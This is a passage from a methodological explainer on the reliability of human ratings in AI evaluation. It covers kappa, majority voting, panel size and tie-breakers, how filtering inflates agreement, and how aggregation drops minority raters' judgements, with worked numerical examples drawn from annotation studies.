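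*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) defines a ranking's stability as the average Kendall's tau between the ranking from all raters and the ranking from a random subset of them. It claims that a ranking based on majority labels can't be perfectly stable if even one label depends on a single vote. This claim is too strong, because one changed label can't reorder two systems whose scores are far apart, and the paper's proof sketch assumes that the score gaps are small.

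Their alternative estimates each rater's pattern of errors and gives answers partial credit. They show that its rankings become stable as the number of items grows, but only if every item has a true quality level and their model describes the raters correctly. If two groups of raters want different things, their rankings ought to differ.

### An absolute rate

A claim such as "12% of outputs are harmful" is much more fragile than a comparison. When harm is rare, most answers are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If t is the true rate and raters are equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers:

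observed rate = t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − a)

| Raters' accuracy | Kappa | True rate when raters flag 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 2.5% |
| 95% | 0.55 | 7.8% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 11.2% |

Even at a kappa of 0.91, the estimate is off by nearly a percentage point. Researchers also cannot work back from kappa to the true rate, because the raters may make a different kind of mistake. If they never raise a false alarm but miss 40% of the harmful answers, an observed 12% means a true rate of 20%, and kappa is again about 0.55. Two raters would produce almost the same table of labels as in the 7.8% case. Rating more answers would make the 12% estimate more precise but would not show which true rate produced it. To find that out, researchers need to check samples of both flagged and unflagged answers against a more careful judgement.

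A comparison of two rates holds up better. If a second system's true rate of harm is 5%, the 90% accurate raters will flag 14% of its answers, against 12% for the system whose true rate is 2.5%. The raters rank the systems correctly, although the one that is twice as harmful appears only a sixth worse. The gap shrinks from 2.5 points to 2, a smaller reduction than the square root of kappa would suggest, because false alarms raise both rates by similar amounts. But the false alarms also add noise, so detecting the difference would take about 4,400 answers per system instead of 900.

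Under the opinion model, 12% is the share of judgements in which people like these raters would call an answer harmful. Kappa helps to interpret this rate, because it is 1 if everyone objects to the same 12% of answers and 0 if 12% of people object to each answer. A developer would need to respond differently to these two situations, even though the rate is the same.

### The label of a single item

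With two balanced labels, kappa must be about 0.81 for a single rater's label to be 95% likely to be right. At a kappa of 0.25, one label in four is wrong. Rare labels are even less reliable. When the 90% accurate raters flag 12% of answers and the true rate is 2.5%, only 19% of the flagged answers are harmful, so deleting answers or penalising a model because of single flags would be wrong about four times out of five.

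If an item has no right label, the aim is to estimate the share of people who would choose each label. When opinion is evenly divided, ten raters give a 95% margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Reducing it to ten points takes about 100 raters per item, which few studies can afford for more than a handful of items.

### Why more items cannot replace more raters

The sample sizes above assume that every judgement is independent. That assumption fails when the same few people judge everything.

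Raters may differ in how often they prefer the new chatbot. If their personal rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 around an average of 55%, one rater might choose it on 45% of prompts and another on 65%. When three such raters judge every prompt, the standard error due to the choice of raters is 0.10 / √3 = 0.058. Adding prompts measures these three people's preferences more precisely but adds no information about anyone else's. The full formula is:

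standard error² = (variance between raters / number of raters) + (variance between items / number of items) + (remaining variance / number of ratings)

The table assumes a total variance of 0.25, which is the variance of a yes-or-no judgement with an even split. Of this, 0.01 is between raters, 0.0625 is between items, and 0.1775 remains. These variances correspond to a kappa of about 0.25.

| Raters | Items | Ratings per item | Total ratings | Standard error |
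|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 0.058 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.021 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.012 |

Even with unlimited prompts, the 95% interval around the three raters' 55% would run from about 44% to 66%. In practice it would be wider, because three people are too few to estimate how much raters vary. Treating 3,000 ratings from three people as independent would give a standard error of 0.009, less than a sixth of the correct value. Spreading the same ratings over 30 people would reduce the true standard error by almost two thirds at no extra cost per rating.

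Researchers can estimate the variation between raters from each rater's own results. If raters who each judged 100 prompts have personal rates with a standard deviation of 0.11, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.05. Removing that leaves √(0.11² − 0.05²), or about 0.10.

This error matters only if the claim extends beyond the raters in the study. It doesn't matter to a company that only wants to know what its own three policy reviewers think, because all three rated the outputs. Differences in strictness largely cancel out when each rater judges both systems, but differences in taste remain.

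### Tracking raters across items

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much it matters that one person rates many items. They used three data sets that identify the raters:

- DICES-350 has 350 chatbot conversations, and all 123 raters judged the safety of every one.
- Stanford Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 raters judged in batches of 20.
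- D3code has 4,554 items, which 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged for offensiveness.

The researchers simulated reference labels and the outputs of two models by drawing from the same real ratings. They then changed a fraction of the second model's outputs at random, so a good test should show that the second model is worse.

The simpler version of the simulation draws raters separately for each item, as earlier studies had done. The more realistic version keeps the same raters together across items, or across a batch for Toxicity. The table shows the smallest number of ratings with a significant result. "Accuracy" is how often a model's most common label matches the raters' most common label, and "mean absolute error" compares the full mix of labels.

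| Data, measure and share of outputs changed | Raters not tracked | Raters tracked |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy, 30% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES, accuracy, 20% | 25,000 | not reached at 50,000 |
| DICES, mean absolute error, 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy, 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error, 30% | 500 | 1,000 |

In the first row, the p-value rises from 0.019 to 0.045 with the same budget, so a result that looked safe becomes borderline. Tracking raters also changed the best way to use the budget. For mean absolute error with 30% of outputs changed, the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity. Pandita and colleagues conclude that evaluation data sets should have more raters per item.

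There is strong evidence that ignoring raters makes tests overconfident, since every comparison in the table either supports this or shows no change in budget. The exact numbers are less useful. Toxicity has only five ratings per comment, so drawing 20 repeats the same people's opinions. On DICES, 1,000 ratings at 100 per item cover only ten conversations, which was enough because the random changes made the second model slightly worse on every kind of conversation. Real systems do better on some prompts and worse on others, so ten prompts would be far too few to compare them.

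### More items or more ratings per item?

A fixed budget can buy one rating on each of many items or several ratings on fewer items. Under the error model, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per item is best for finding the more accurate of two binary classifiers (programs that sort items into two categories). In the chatbot example, raters who are 75% accurate need about 780 judgements, one per prompt, to detect a true win rate of 60%. Taking the majority vote of three judgements per prompt raises label accuracy to 84% and reduces the number of prompts needed to about 410, but it requires 1,240 judgements. The second design is cheaper only if prompts are expensive relative to judgements.

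Riley and colleagues found the same for rankings of translation systems. Rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. However, they used trained professional raters and warn that the result may not carry over to non-experts.

Other measures benefit from more ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran simulations based on seven data sets. With 1,000 items, a test using mean absolute error needed at least 25 ratings per item. When the test instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters' average, adding items helped more than adding ratings. Small changes in the averages rarely alter which model is closer, so further ratings of the same item add little.

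*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split for unordered labels. On DICES, comparing two models by accuracy took 1,000 ratings, with one per item. Total variation measures how far a model's mix of labels is from the raters' mix, which one or two ratings per item can't show. Comparing the models by this measure took only 500 ratings, with 80 per item.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of this research, Korn and Welty (2026) warn that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few. The warning applies mainly to studies of the full range of opinion. When the goal is to match a majority label, they too recommend more items.

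A new study should not adopt any of these budgets as is. For accuracy on DICES with a 30% change, *Forest vs Tree* needed 1,000 ratings, one per item, while the 2026 simulation needed 5,000, at 40 per item, even without tracking raters. The two studies simulated the ratings and the worse model differently, and those differences alone changed the required budget fivefold.

A study can have many raters without collecting many ratings per item. To compare two systems, researchers can give each rater a small share of the prompts and collect only one judgement on most prompts. They still need two or more judgements on some prompts to calculate kappa.

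### When raters share the same bias

Random rating errors shrink the measured difference between two systems, but a bias that raters share can reverse it. Suppose a new chatbot gives the better answer on only 40% of prompts. Raters who are 75% accurate and make random errors, with a kappa of about 0.25, will choose it 45% of the time and still correctly rank it second.

A second group of raters is 85% accurate when the two answers are of similar length. But on 40% of prompts, one answer is so much longer that every rater chooses it, and the new chatbot wrote the longer answer in nine out of ten of those cases. The group chooses the new chatbot's answer on 62% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.68. Their agreement is "substantial" on the 1977 scale, but they pick the wrong winner, unlike the first group, whose agreement is only "fair".

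Reidsma and Carletta simulated raters who overused one label. They found that models trained on such data could get test scores that were too high when kappa was below about 0.55, even if the features predicted the true labels very well. They also point out that Krippendorff's cutoff of 0.8 applies only if the remaining disagreement is random.

To check for this, they suggest testing whether two raters' labels are related on only the items where they disagree. If the disagreements follow no pattern, they argue, there should be no relation. However, leaving out the matches creates a relation by itself, because the second rater can't have chosen the first rater's label on any of these items. With three or more labels, researchers need a test of quasi-independence, which allows for the missing matches. With two labels the test can't work, because the raters' labels on these items are always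 opposites. Researchers can instead check whether one rater gave the same label in most of the disagreements.

Neither check would reveal the preference for long answers, because raters who share a bias don't disagree about it. To detect it, researchers have to compare the ratings with the feature they suspect, in this case length. In the example, the new chatbot wins 90% of the comparisons where one answer is much longer, but only 43% of those where the lengths are similar.

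## What a majority vote does to the labels

Majority voting is the usual way to combine several ratings of an item into one label. In the survey *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, 34% of the papers that had to combine ratings used it, 14% had a skilled person settle the labels by hand, and 46% explained their method unclearly or not at all.

A majority vote usually makes labels more repeatable, but how much depends on how the disagreements are spread over the items. Voting can also change the rates a study reports, such as the share of outputs labeled harmful.

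### Labels that rest on one vote

Three raters with yes-or-no labels either agree or split 2 to 1. In a 2-to-1 split, two of the three possible pairs of raters disagree. The average disagreement between pairs is therefore two thirds of the share of split items, which gives:

share of items decided 2 to 1 = 1.5 × pairwise disagreement

With three raters, two balanced labels and a kappa of 0.4, pairs of raters disagree on 30% of items, so 45% of the majority labels come from a 2–1 vote. Each of those labels would have changed if either rater in the majority had chosen differently, whatever the reason for the disagreement.

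In *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how novel the techniques in formal proofs are, three raters judged 76 pairs of proofs. They were unanimous on 49 and split two to one on 27, or 35.5%. In each split, two of the three possible pairs of raters disagreed, so any two raters disagreed 23.7% of the time on average. With balanced labels, that would give a kappa of 0.53, close to the published Fleiss' kappa of 0.519.

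Under the error model, split labels are much less accurate than unanimous ones. At a kappa of 0.4 with balanced labels, each rater is right 82% of the time. Unanimous labels from three raters are then right 99% of the time, but 2-to-1 labels are right only 82% of the time, the same as a single rater, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave the evidence of only one vote. A 3-to-2 split among five raters is also no more accurate than a single rater.

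### Two raters and a tie-breaker

To save money, many studies have two people rate every item and call in a third only when they disagree. With yes-or-no labels, this produces the same labels as a vote of three, as long as the third person comes from the same pool of raters and doesn't see the first two labels. A third vote couldn't change the result when the first two agree. If the first two disagree on 30% of items, this method takes an average of 2.3 ratings per item instead of 3.

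Using a third rater only for disputed answers hides some of the disagreement. In the three-rater chatbot study, A and B agreed on 70 answers, but C disagreed with them on 15 of those. Had C rated only the disputed answers, the study would have shown 30 split decisions instead of 45. Researchers also have to calculate kappa from the first two raters alone, because the third rates only the items they disagreed on.

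If a senior researcher breaks the ties, the procedure is no longer an ordinary vote of three. A and B both found 45 answers helpful and disagreed on 30. C found 20 of those 30 helpful, which brought the total to 65. A senior researcher who liked all 30 would raise it to 75, and one who liked none would leave it at 45. The senior researcher could move the result by 30 percentage points without overruling A and B wherever they agreed. Hiding which system wrote each answer is especially important if the researcher helped build one of the systems.

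A third rater who sees the first two labels isn't giving an independent opinion. They may side with the colleague they trust more, or look for reasons to support one of the two labels. Researchers can avoid this by hiding the earlier labels and mixing the disputed items with others.

An expert tie-breaker can be worthwhile under the error model. If the first two raters are each 82% accurate and the expert is 95% accurate, the final labels are about 95% accurate, compared with 91% for a majority vote of three ordinary raters. The expert never sees the roughly 3% of items on which the first two raters agree on the wrong label, so those errors remain. Under the opinion model, the expert only replaces a split between two raters with one person's opinion.

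The third voter can also be a language model. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a study of job advertisements, two people and a language model labelled each posting independently, and the majority vote decided the label. When the two people disagree on a yes-or-no label, the model's vote settles it. Any consistent bias in the model therefore affects the final labels mostly where the two people disagreed.

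### When no label has a majority

With more than two labels, three raters can each choose a different one. Suppose 40% of people would give a chatbot answer a 3 on a five-point scale, 20% would give it a 2, 20% a 4, 10% a 1, and 10% a 5. A panel of three would have no majority 38% of the time. A panel of five would have none 55% of the time, because a majority would require three matching scores instead of two.

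Many researchers accept the most common label even if fewer than half of the panel chose it. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation with a chatbot. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the items. The study calls a winning score with two of the five votes a "plurality". In such cases, three raters did not choose the winning score, and another score may also have had two votes.

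Panels with an even number of raters can also tie. For *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a data set of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, twelve people voted on how to label the parts of each argument. They were unanimous on only 29% of the 2,881 labels and tied on 76, which a designated adjudicator decided. The data set includes every original label, so its users can tell a narrow majority from a near-unanimous one.

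Researchers can drop an item that has no majority label, but the results then apply only to items on which raters agreed more easily.

Researchers can also average the ratings. *RFEval* (2026), a test of whether AI models' reasoning is faithful, did this for items with two raters. If the labels are yes or no, a disagreement between two raters becomes 0.5 and stays visible in the data. On longer scales, an average can hide a sharp division. Vanbelle and Albert (2009), in *Agreement Between Two Independent Groups of Raters*, imagine ten people who score an item from 1 to 5. Three choose 1, two choose 2 and five choose 5. The most common score is 5, the median could be anything from 2 to 5, and the mean rounds to 3, which nobody chose.

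Annotators can also discuss their disagreements before the majority label is taken. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, three people labelled the items independently, discussed the conflicts and then finalised their individual labels. This gave a majority label for all 299 items, including two on which one person could not decide. But the published agreement was measured after the discussion, as in the second round of SummEval.

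Finally, researchers can pick one of each item's ratings at random. This leaves the study's overall rates unchanged on average, but it wastes the other ratings. Suppose two people give yes-or-no labels and a coin toss settles their disagreements. If each is right with probability a, the final label is right with probability a² + a(1 − a), which equals a, so the second rater doesn't make the labels more accurate. Similarly, majority labels from four raters, with a coin toss for ties, are no more accurate than those from three.

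### How well two panels would agree

Panel reliability is the chance-corrected agreement between the combined labels of two separate panels. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) argues that studies using combined labels should report it, because kappa measures only the reliability of individual ratings.

Wong and Paritosh tested the idea on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs, each with 13 human scores from 1 to 10 for similarity of meaning. Researchers use only the mean of each pair's 13 scores. Wong and Paritosh repeated the study twice with new raters, again collecting 13 scores per pair. Krippendorff's alpha between the two repetitions was 0.574 for single scores and 0.940 for the means of 13 scores.

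A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 predicts this improvement. If one rater's scores have reliability r, then for the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For r = 0.574 and k = 13, the formula gives 0.946. Wong and Paritosh found that its results were close to the measured values even when they estimated r from only two ratings per word pair. Kraemer showed that the formula also holds approximately for the share of raters who say "yes". If kappa is 0.4, that share has a reliability of 0.67 with three raters and 0.77 with five.

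Unlike an average, a majority vote turns each share into a yes or no, so votes of 2 to 1 and 3 to 0 produce the same label. The next table compares averages with majority labels in three situations, all with balanced labels and a kappa of 0.4. The opinion model uses the Beta(0.75, 0.75) distribution from earlier, in which opinions range from near unanimity to an even split. In the last column, people are unanimous about 40% of the items and evenly divided on the rest.

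| Raters per panel | Average, any pattern | Majority, error model | Majority, opinion model | Majority, 60% of items evenly divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

Under the error model, the majority of three voters is right on 91% of items, and the majority of five is right on 95%. A fresh panel of the same size would reverse 16% of the labels with three voters and 9% with five. Under the opinion model, it would reverse 22% with three and 19% with five. Larger panels help less here because many items are close calls, and a few extra votes can't reliably show which side is slightly ahead. In the last column, voting doesn't help. A fresh panel of any odd size reverses 30% of all labels, because the majority label of an evenly divided item is a coin toss.

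Wong and Paritosh knew of no coefficient for the reliability of majority votes and called for one. The table shows that this reliability can't be calculated from kappa alone, since with three voters a kappa of 0.4 can give a reliability of 0.68, 0.55 or 0.40. A formula would also have to include how the votes divide on each item.

Three ratings per item are not enough to tell the three patterns apart, because all three produce the same share of split votes. The bootstrap, which redraws each item's ratings with replacement, would therefore estimate a panel reliability of about 0.65 in every case. That estimate would be roughly right under the error model and far too high for the evenly divided items.

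With five ratings, the expected share of 3-to-2 splits is 23% under the error model, 29% under the opinion model and 38% when 60% of items are evenly divided.

Researchers can measure the reliability of majority labels directly by having a second panel rate a sample of the items and calculating kappa between the two sets of majority labels. If a study already has six independent ratings per item, researchers can divide them at random into two panels of three. They should repeat the division many times and average the kappas. This works if the raters are interchangeable. If a few people rated everything, it would be better to keep each person in the same panel across items, since their habits affect many labels at once.

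Panel reliability depends on the number of raters, so comparing the quality of different groups requires adjusting for size. In SummEval, the average coherence scores of five crowdworkers were slightly more reliable than those of three experts. But Narayanan also estimates that a single expert's scores were more reliable than a single crowdworker's, at 0.56 against 0.49. With three raters in each panel, the crowdworkers' reliability would fall to about 0.75, below the experts' 0.79.

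A panel can also be highly reliable when its raters are very inconsistent. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of the average rating reaches 0.80 with six raters if kappa is 0.4, and with 36 raters if kappa is 0.1. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the 1977 verbal scale should apply to panel reliability, and recommend reporting the reliability of both the individual and the combined ratings.

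### What changed when 100 people voted

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, tested how well majority votes from a few raters match those from many. Their raters read a short context and a statement, then judged whether the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. This task is probably less subjective than rating helpfulness or beauty.

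From two existing data sets, SNLI and MNLI, the researchers selected items on which only three of the original five raters had chosen the winning label, and collected 100 new labels for each item. In a third set, αNLI, raters chose the more likely of two explanations. It originally had one label per item, and the researchers collected new labels for the whole development set.

| Data set | Original votes for the label | Items | Labels that changed |
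|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3 of 5 | 1,514 | 25% |
| MNLI | 3 of 5 | 1,599 | 32% |
| αNLI | 1 of 1 | 1,532 | 11% |

The two models above give rough estimates of how often a very large panel would reverse a 3-to-2 decision. With two balanced labels and a kappa of 0.4, the estimate is 18% under the error model and 34% under the opinion model. The results for SNLI and MNLI fall between these, although those tasks had three labels and probably a different kappa.

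The changes were much rarer across the full development sets of about 10,000 items each, at 3.8% for SNLI and 5.1% for MNLI. These are minimum figures, because Nie and colleagues did not collect new labels for items with four or five matching votes. The αNLI result shows that one label can be enough for most items if the task is clear.

Some reversals were extreme. One context describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. The original five raters voted 3 to 2 that this was definitely correct. Of the 100 new raters, 93 chose "neither". Five people drawn from the new group would produce the original result about three times in 1,000. A few such results are likely to occur by chance among 10,000 items, but the two groups may also have understood "definitely" differently. The new raters had to pass a test and received corrections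 on clear examples while they worked, which may have taught them a stricter reading.

In other cases, more votes did not produce a clear winner. Another item split 3 to 2 with five votes and 50 to 50 with 100. Even 100 ratings can't establish a dependable majority label for such items, and the split is the more useful finding.

### Voting changes the totals

Voting pushes each item's label towards the view that more than half of people hold. It can therefore change a study's overall rates even if the same kinds of people rate the same outputs. The table shows the expected result for different panel sizes.

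| Situation | One rater | Three voters | Five voters | Very many voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X: 30% of people find each output offensive | 30% | 22% | 16% | 0% |
| System Y: everyone finds the same 20% of outputs offensive | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% of people prefer a new chatbot on every prompt | 60% | 65% | 68% | 100% |
| 2.5% of outputs are harmful, and raters are 90% accurate | 12% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

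Each output of system X offends 30% of people. A panel of three flags an output if two or three of its members object, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. As panels grow, objectors become less likely to outnumber the rest, and eventually the majority vote flags none of the outputs.

Changing the number of voters can reverse the order of two systems. With one rater or three, system X looks more offensive than system Y. With five, X looks less offensive, with a rate of 16% against 20% for Y. Both results are correct, because single ratings measure how often a person will object to an output, while majority labels measure how often most of a panel will. Majority-label rates from two studies therefore can't be compared if the panels were different sizes.

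A win rate changes in the same way. If 60% of people prefer the new chatbot on every prompt, the majority of a panel of three will prefer it on about 65% of prompts. Its lead appears to grow from 20 percentage points to 30, although nobody's opinion has changed. Under the opinion model, researchers who want the share of people in favour should count the individual ratings rather than the majority labels.

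Voting helps in the last row of the table, which follows the error model. Most false alarms come from only one rater, so a vote removes them and the rate moves towards the true 2.5%. With three voters, 47% of the flagged outputs are harmful, compared with 19% for a single rater.

Majority voting improves accuracy only if raters are more likely to be right than wrong about an item. Suppose a summary contains an invented date that only 30% of raters notice. One rater has a 30% chance of catching it, but a majority vote has a 22% chance with three raters and a 16% chance with five. If a single flag were enough, three raters would catch it 66% of the time. That rule also accepts every false alarm, so it is better to have someone check each flag against the source.

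The shift carries over to models trained on the labels. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) proves that a classifier fitted to individual labels can recover the true probability of a rater choosing each label. A classifier fitted to majority labels learns the probability of a panel choosing each label, so its predictions become more extreme as panels grow. For the chatbot that 60% of people prefer, a model trained on the majority votes of three raters would learn to predict 65%.

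In an example from *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021), one of two classifiers had the lower prediction error against single ratings but the higher error against majority votes of three ratings. The differences were tiny, at 0.0002 and 0.0014, so the example proves only that a majority vote can reverse which classifier appears better.

### Kappa after the disagreements are gone

Some researchers remove disputed ratings or items before they calculate kappa, so the result partly measures how much disagreement they removed. Suppose three people toss coins to label 1,000 items. Their kappa will be about 0, but all three will agree by chance on about 250 items. If researchers keep only those items, kappa will be 1.

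Removing the dissenting ratings from each item has the same effect. Five yes-or-no ratings always include at least three that match, so a researcher who collects five and keeps the three most similar will always find perfect agreement, even if the raters answered at random.

A milder filter can also produce a respectable kappa from random scores. Suppose three people choose scores from 1 to 5 at random, and the researcher drops every item on which any two scores differ by more than two points. About 52% of the items remain, and their kappa with quadratic weights is 0.50, which is "moderate" on the 1977 scale.

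In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used similar filters on a data set of chatbot answers for training reward models, which score answers to help train other models. Three people rated each answer on five qualities, using a five-point scale. If their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more people rated the answer. Answers had 3.41 raters on average, which suggests that about a fifth of them got the two extra raters. The researchers then kept only the three ratings that agreed most.

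They also clarified the guidelines, had people review the ratings, and removed raters who seemed untrustworthy or often disagreed with others. Finally, they dropped prompts if the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer were more than two points apart, which removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, they excluded about half of all ratings.

| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness | First ratings | After improvements | After the final filter |
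|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |

The last three columns give Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights. The increase from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness comes from both real improvements, such as clearer guidelines, and the selection of matching ratings. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

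The final increase is easier to explain. The filter was based only on helpfulness, and kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, which is closely related to it. Kappa rose by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which have little to do with helpfulness. We would expect this pattern if the filter removed the largest disagreements about helpfulness and nobody became a better rater.

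Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may differ because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding, and they chose the two-point limit as a compromise. Removing noisy ratings may well improve a training set. But the final 0.791 measures agreement among the ratings they kept, so two new people rating new answers would probably agree less.

Dropping items can also inflate agreement between panels. Vanbelle and Albert compared 11 medical experts with 39 students on 34 questions about clinical cases, using a five-point scale. The average weighted kappa between one expert and one student was 0.35. When they compared each group's most common answer, they had to drop two questions that had no single most common answer, and kappa rose to 0.60. When they counted only answers chosen by more than half of a group, they had to drop 16 questions, and kappa on the other 18 was 0.82.

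The increase from 0.35 to 0.60 is mostly a real benefit of combining many opinions. The further increase to 0.82 came from a stricter rule that excluded 14 more questions, and Vanbelle and Albert warn that such estimates are "over-optimistic". Both figures have standard errors of 0.11, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* found that 29 of the 46 papers that reported removing data filtered by agreement. The survey recommends finding out why people disagreed before removing anything, and improving the guidelines instead of filtering where possible. If researchers filter, they should first calculate kappa on all the independent ratings, then report how many ratings and items each rule removed. They should also keep the removed ratings so that others can check whether the rule excluded careless work or unpopular opinions.

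## Whose judgements a majority label leaves out

Suppose a fifth of raters find jokes about disability harmful and the rest don't. A random panel of three will label such a joke harmful about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104), and a panel of five about 6% of the time. Larger panels make the labels more repeatable, but they also remove more of this group's judgements.

The study's overall figures would show little sign of the smaller group's disagreement. Suppose that, out of 1,000 outputs, everyone finds 100 harmful, only the smaller group objects to another 100 (the jokes), and nobody objects to the remaining 800. Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.85, or "almost perfect" on the 1977 scale. Panels of three would label about 110 outputs as harmful. Raters in the smaller group would agree with 91% of the labels, but 90 of the 200 outputs they consider harmful would be labelled "acceptable".

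Training a model on these labels can remove what remains of the minority's judgements. About ten of the jokes are labelled harmful, but only because of who happened to be on their panels, so nothing in the text distinguishes them from the other 90. A classifier that picks the more likely label will label all 100 acceptable. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that two sentences containing the same offensive phrase can also get opposite labels because different people voted on them.

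The votes on each joke would look the same if there were no such group and each rater objected to a random fifth of the jokes. Each rater would then be outvoted only occasionally. To tell these situations apart, researchers need to know which rater cast which vote.

### Raters who rarely match the majority

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) calculated Cohen's kappa between each rater's labels and the majority labels in three data sets. Of the 82 people who labelled online posts for disgust, 27 had a kappa below 0.3. In a sentiment data set, more than 450 of the 1,481 raters had similarly low agreement.

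Some of these people may not have held unusual views. The emotion labels were rare, at roughly 2% to 4% of ratings, and rare labels lower kappa. The sentiment raters labelled only 40 texts each on average, so one rater's kappa could be off by nearly 0.3 in either direction. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that careless work or misunderstanding may also explain some of the low kappas.

The sentiment data included the raters' backgrounds. Kappa with the majority label averaged 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). But individuals varied so much that a randomly chosen White rater would have a higher kappa than a randomly chosen Black rater only about 55% of the time. The test also used 2,390 observations from 1,481 raters, so some raters were probably counted more than once, which would make the p-value too low. Differences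 by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The study provides good evidence that majority labels match some raters much better than others, but only weak evidence that race explains the difference.

### Chatbot conversations and a diverse pool

Recruiting a more diverse pool of raters doesn't solve the problem if a majority vote follows. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the chatbot conversations used in several of the simulations above. For the set of 350 conversations, the researchers recruited US raters from different age and ethnic groups and kept 104 after removing 19 for poor work.

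The majority label differed from the trust and safety experts' label on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and on 4% it was the reverse. A third of all individual ratings were "unsafe", but in a pool of 104 raters, an "unsafe" judgement that only a third share will almost certainly be outvoted.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) highlights a conversation in which a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds cheerfully. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. At those rates, a panel of three Black raters would label it unsafe by majority vote about 78% of the time, and a panel of three White raters about 30% of the time.

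The majority of the whole pool agreed with most of the Black raters. But in a large pool with three White raters for every Black rater, only about 45% would object, so the majority label would be "safe". The example was chosen to illustrate a difference, however. Both groups are also small, so the 95% interval for the gap between them is wide, from about 7 to 60 percentage points.

Data cleaning can also remove dissenters before the vote. Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable raters partly by checking who disagreed with the others unusually often. They then read those raters' answers before excluding anyone, which gives careful dissenters a chance to stay. Cleaning can still change the make-up of the pool. In the dataset of 350 conversations, it removed 19 raters, 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women.

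### Generated images

Rastogi and colleagues used their image ratings to simulate small panels. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one demographic group and five from the other raters, then marked an image unsafe if a panel's average score exceeded a threshold. Out of 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images that panels of other raters would probably have passed. White panels passed 17 that non-White panels would probably have flagged. The choice of raters therefore changed the result for about one in 17 of these images, which were selected for disagreement.

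They also compared the full pool's most common score with the majority vote of five raters trained in safety policy. The policy raters' majority label was "safe" for many images that the pool considered harmful, especially images involving bias. Favouring images with three-to-three splits exaggerates this difference. One of the three "unsafe" judgements always came from the person who submitted the image, so only two of the five policy raters judged it unsafe and their majority label was always "safe".

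*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that diverse raters flagged images of bias that experts considered safe, while experts objected to some violent images that the diverse raters did not. Replacing one group with the other would therefore still leave out some judgements, though different ones.

### Preference data for language models

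Training can leave out a minority's preferences even without a majority vote on the labels. Reward models often learn from people's choices between two answers, and a chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of raters who prefer direct answers and 40% who prefer careful caveats. Even if the reward model learns this split perfectly, a chatbot trained only to maximise the score will give everyone direct answers.

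The paper argues that these losses add up across preferences. If 40% of people are in the minority on each of three unrelated preferences, only 0.6³, or 22%, will get what they want on all three.

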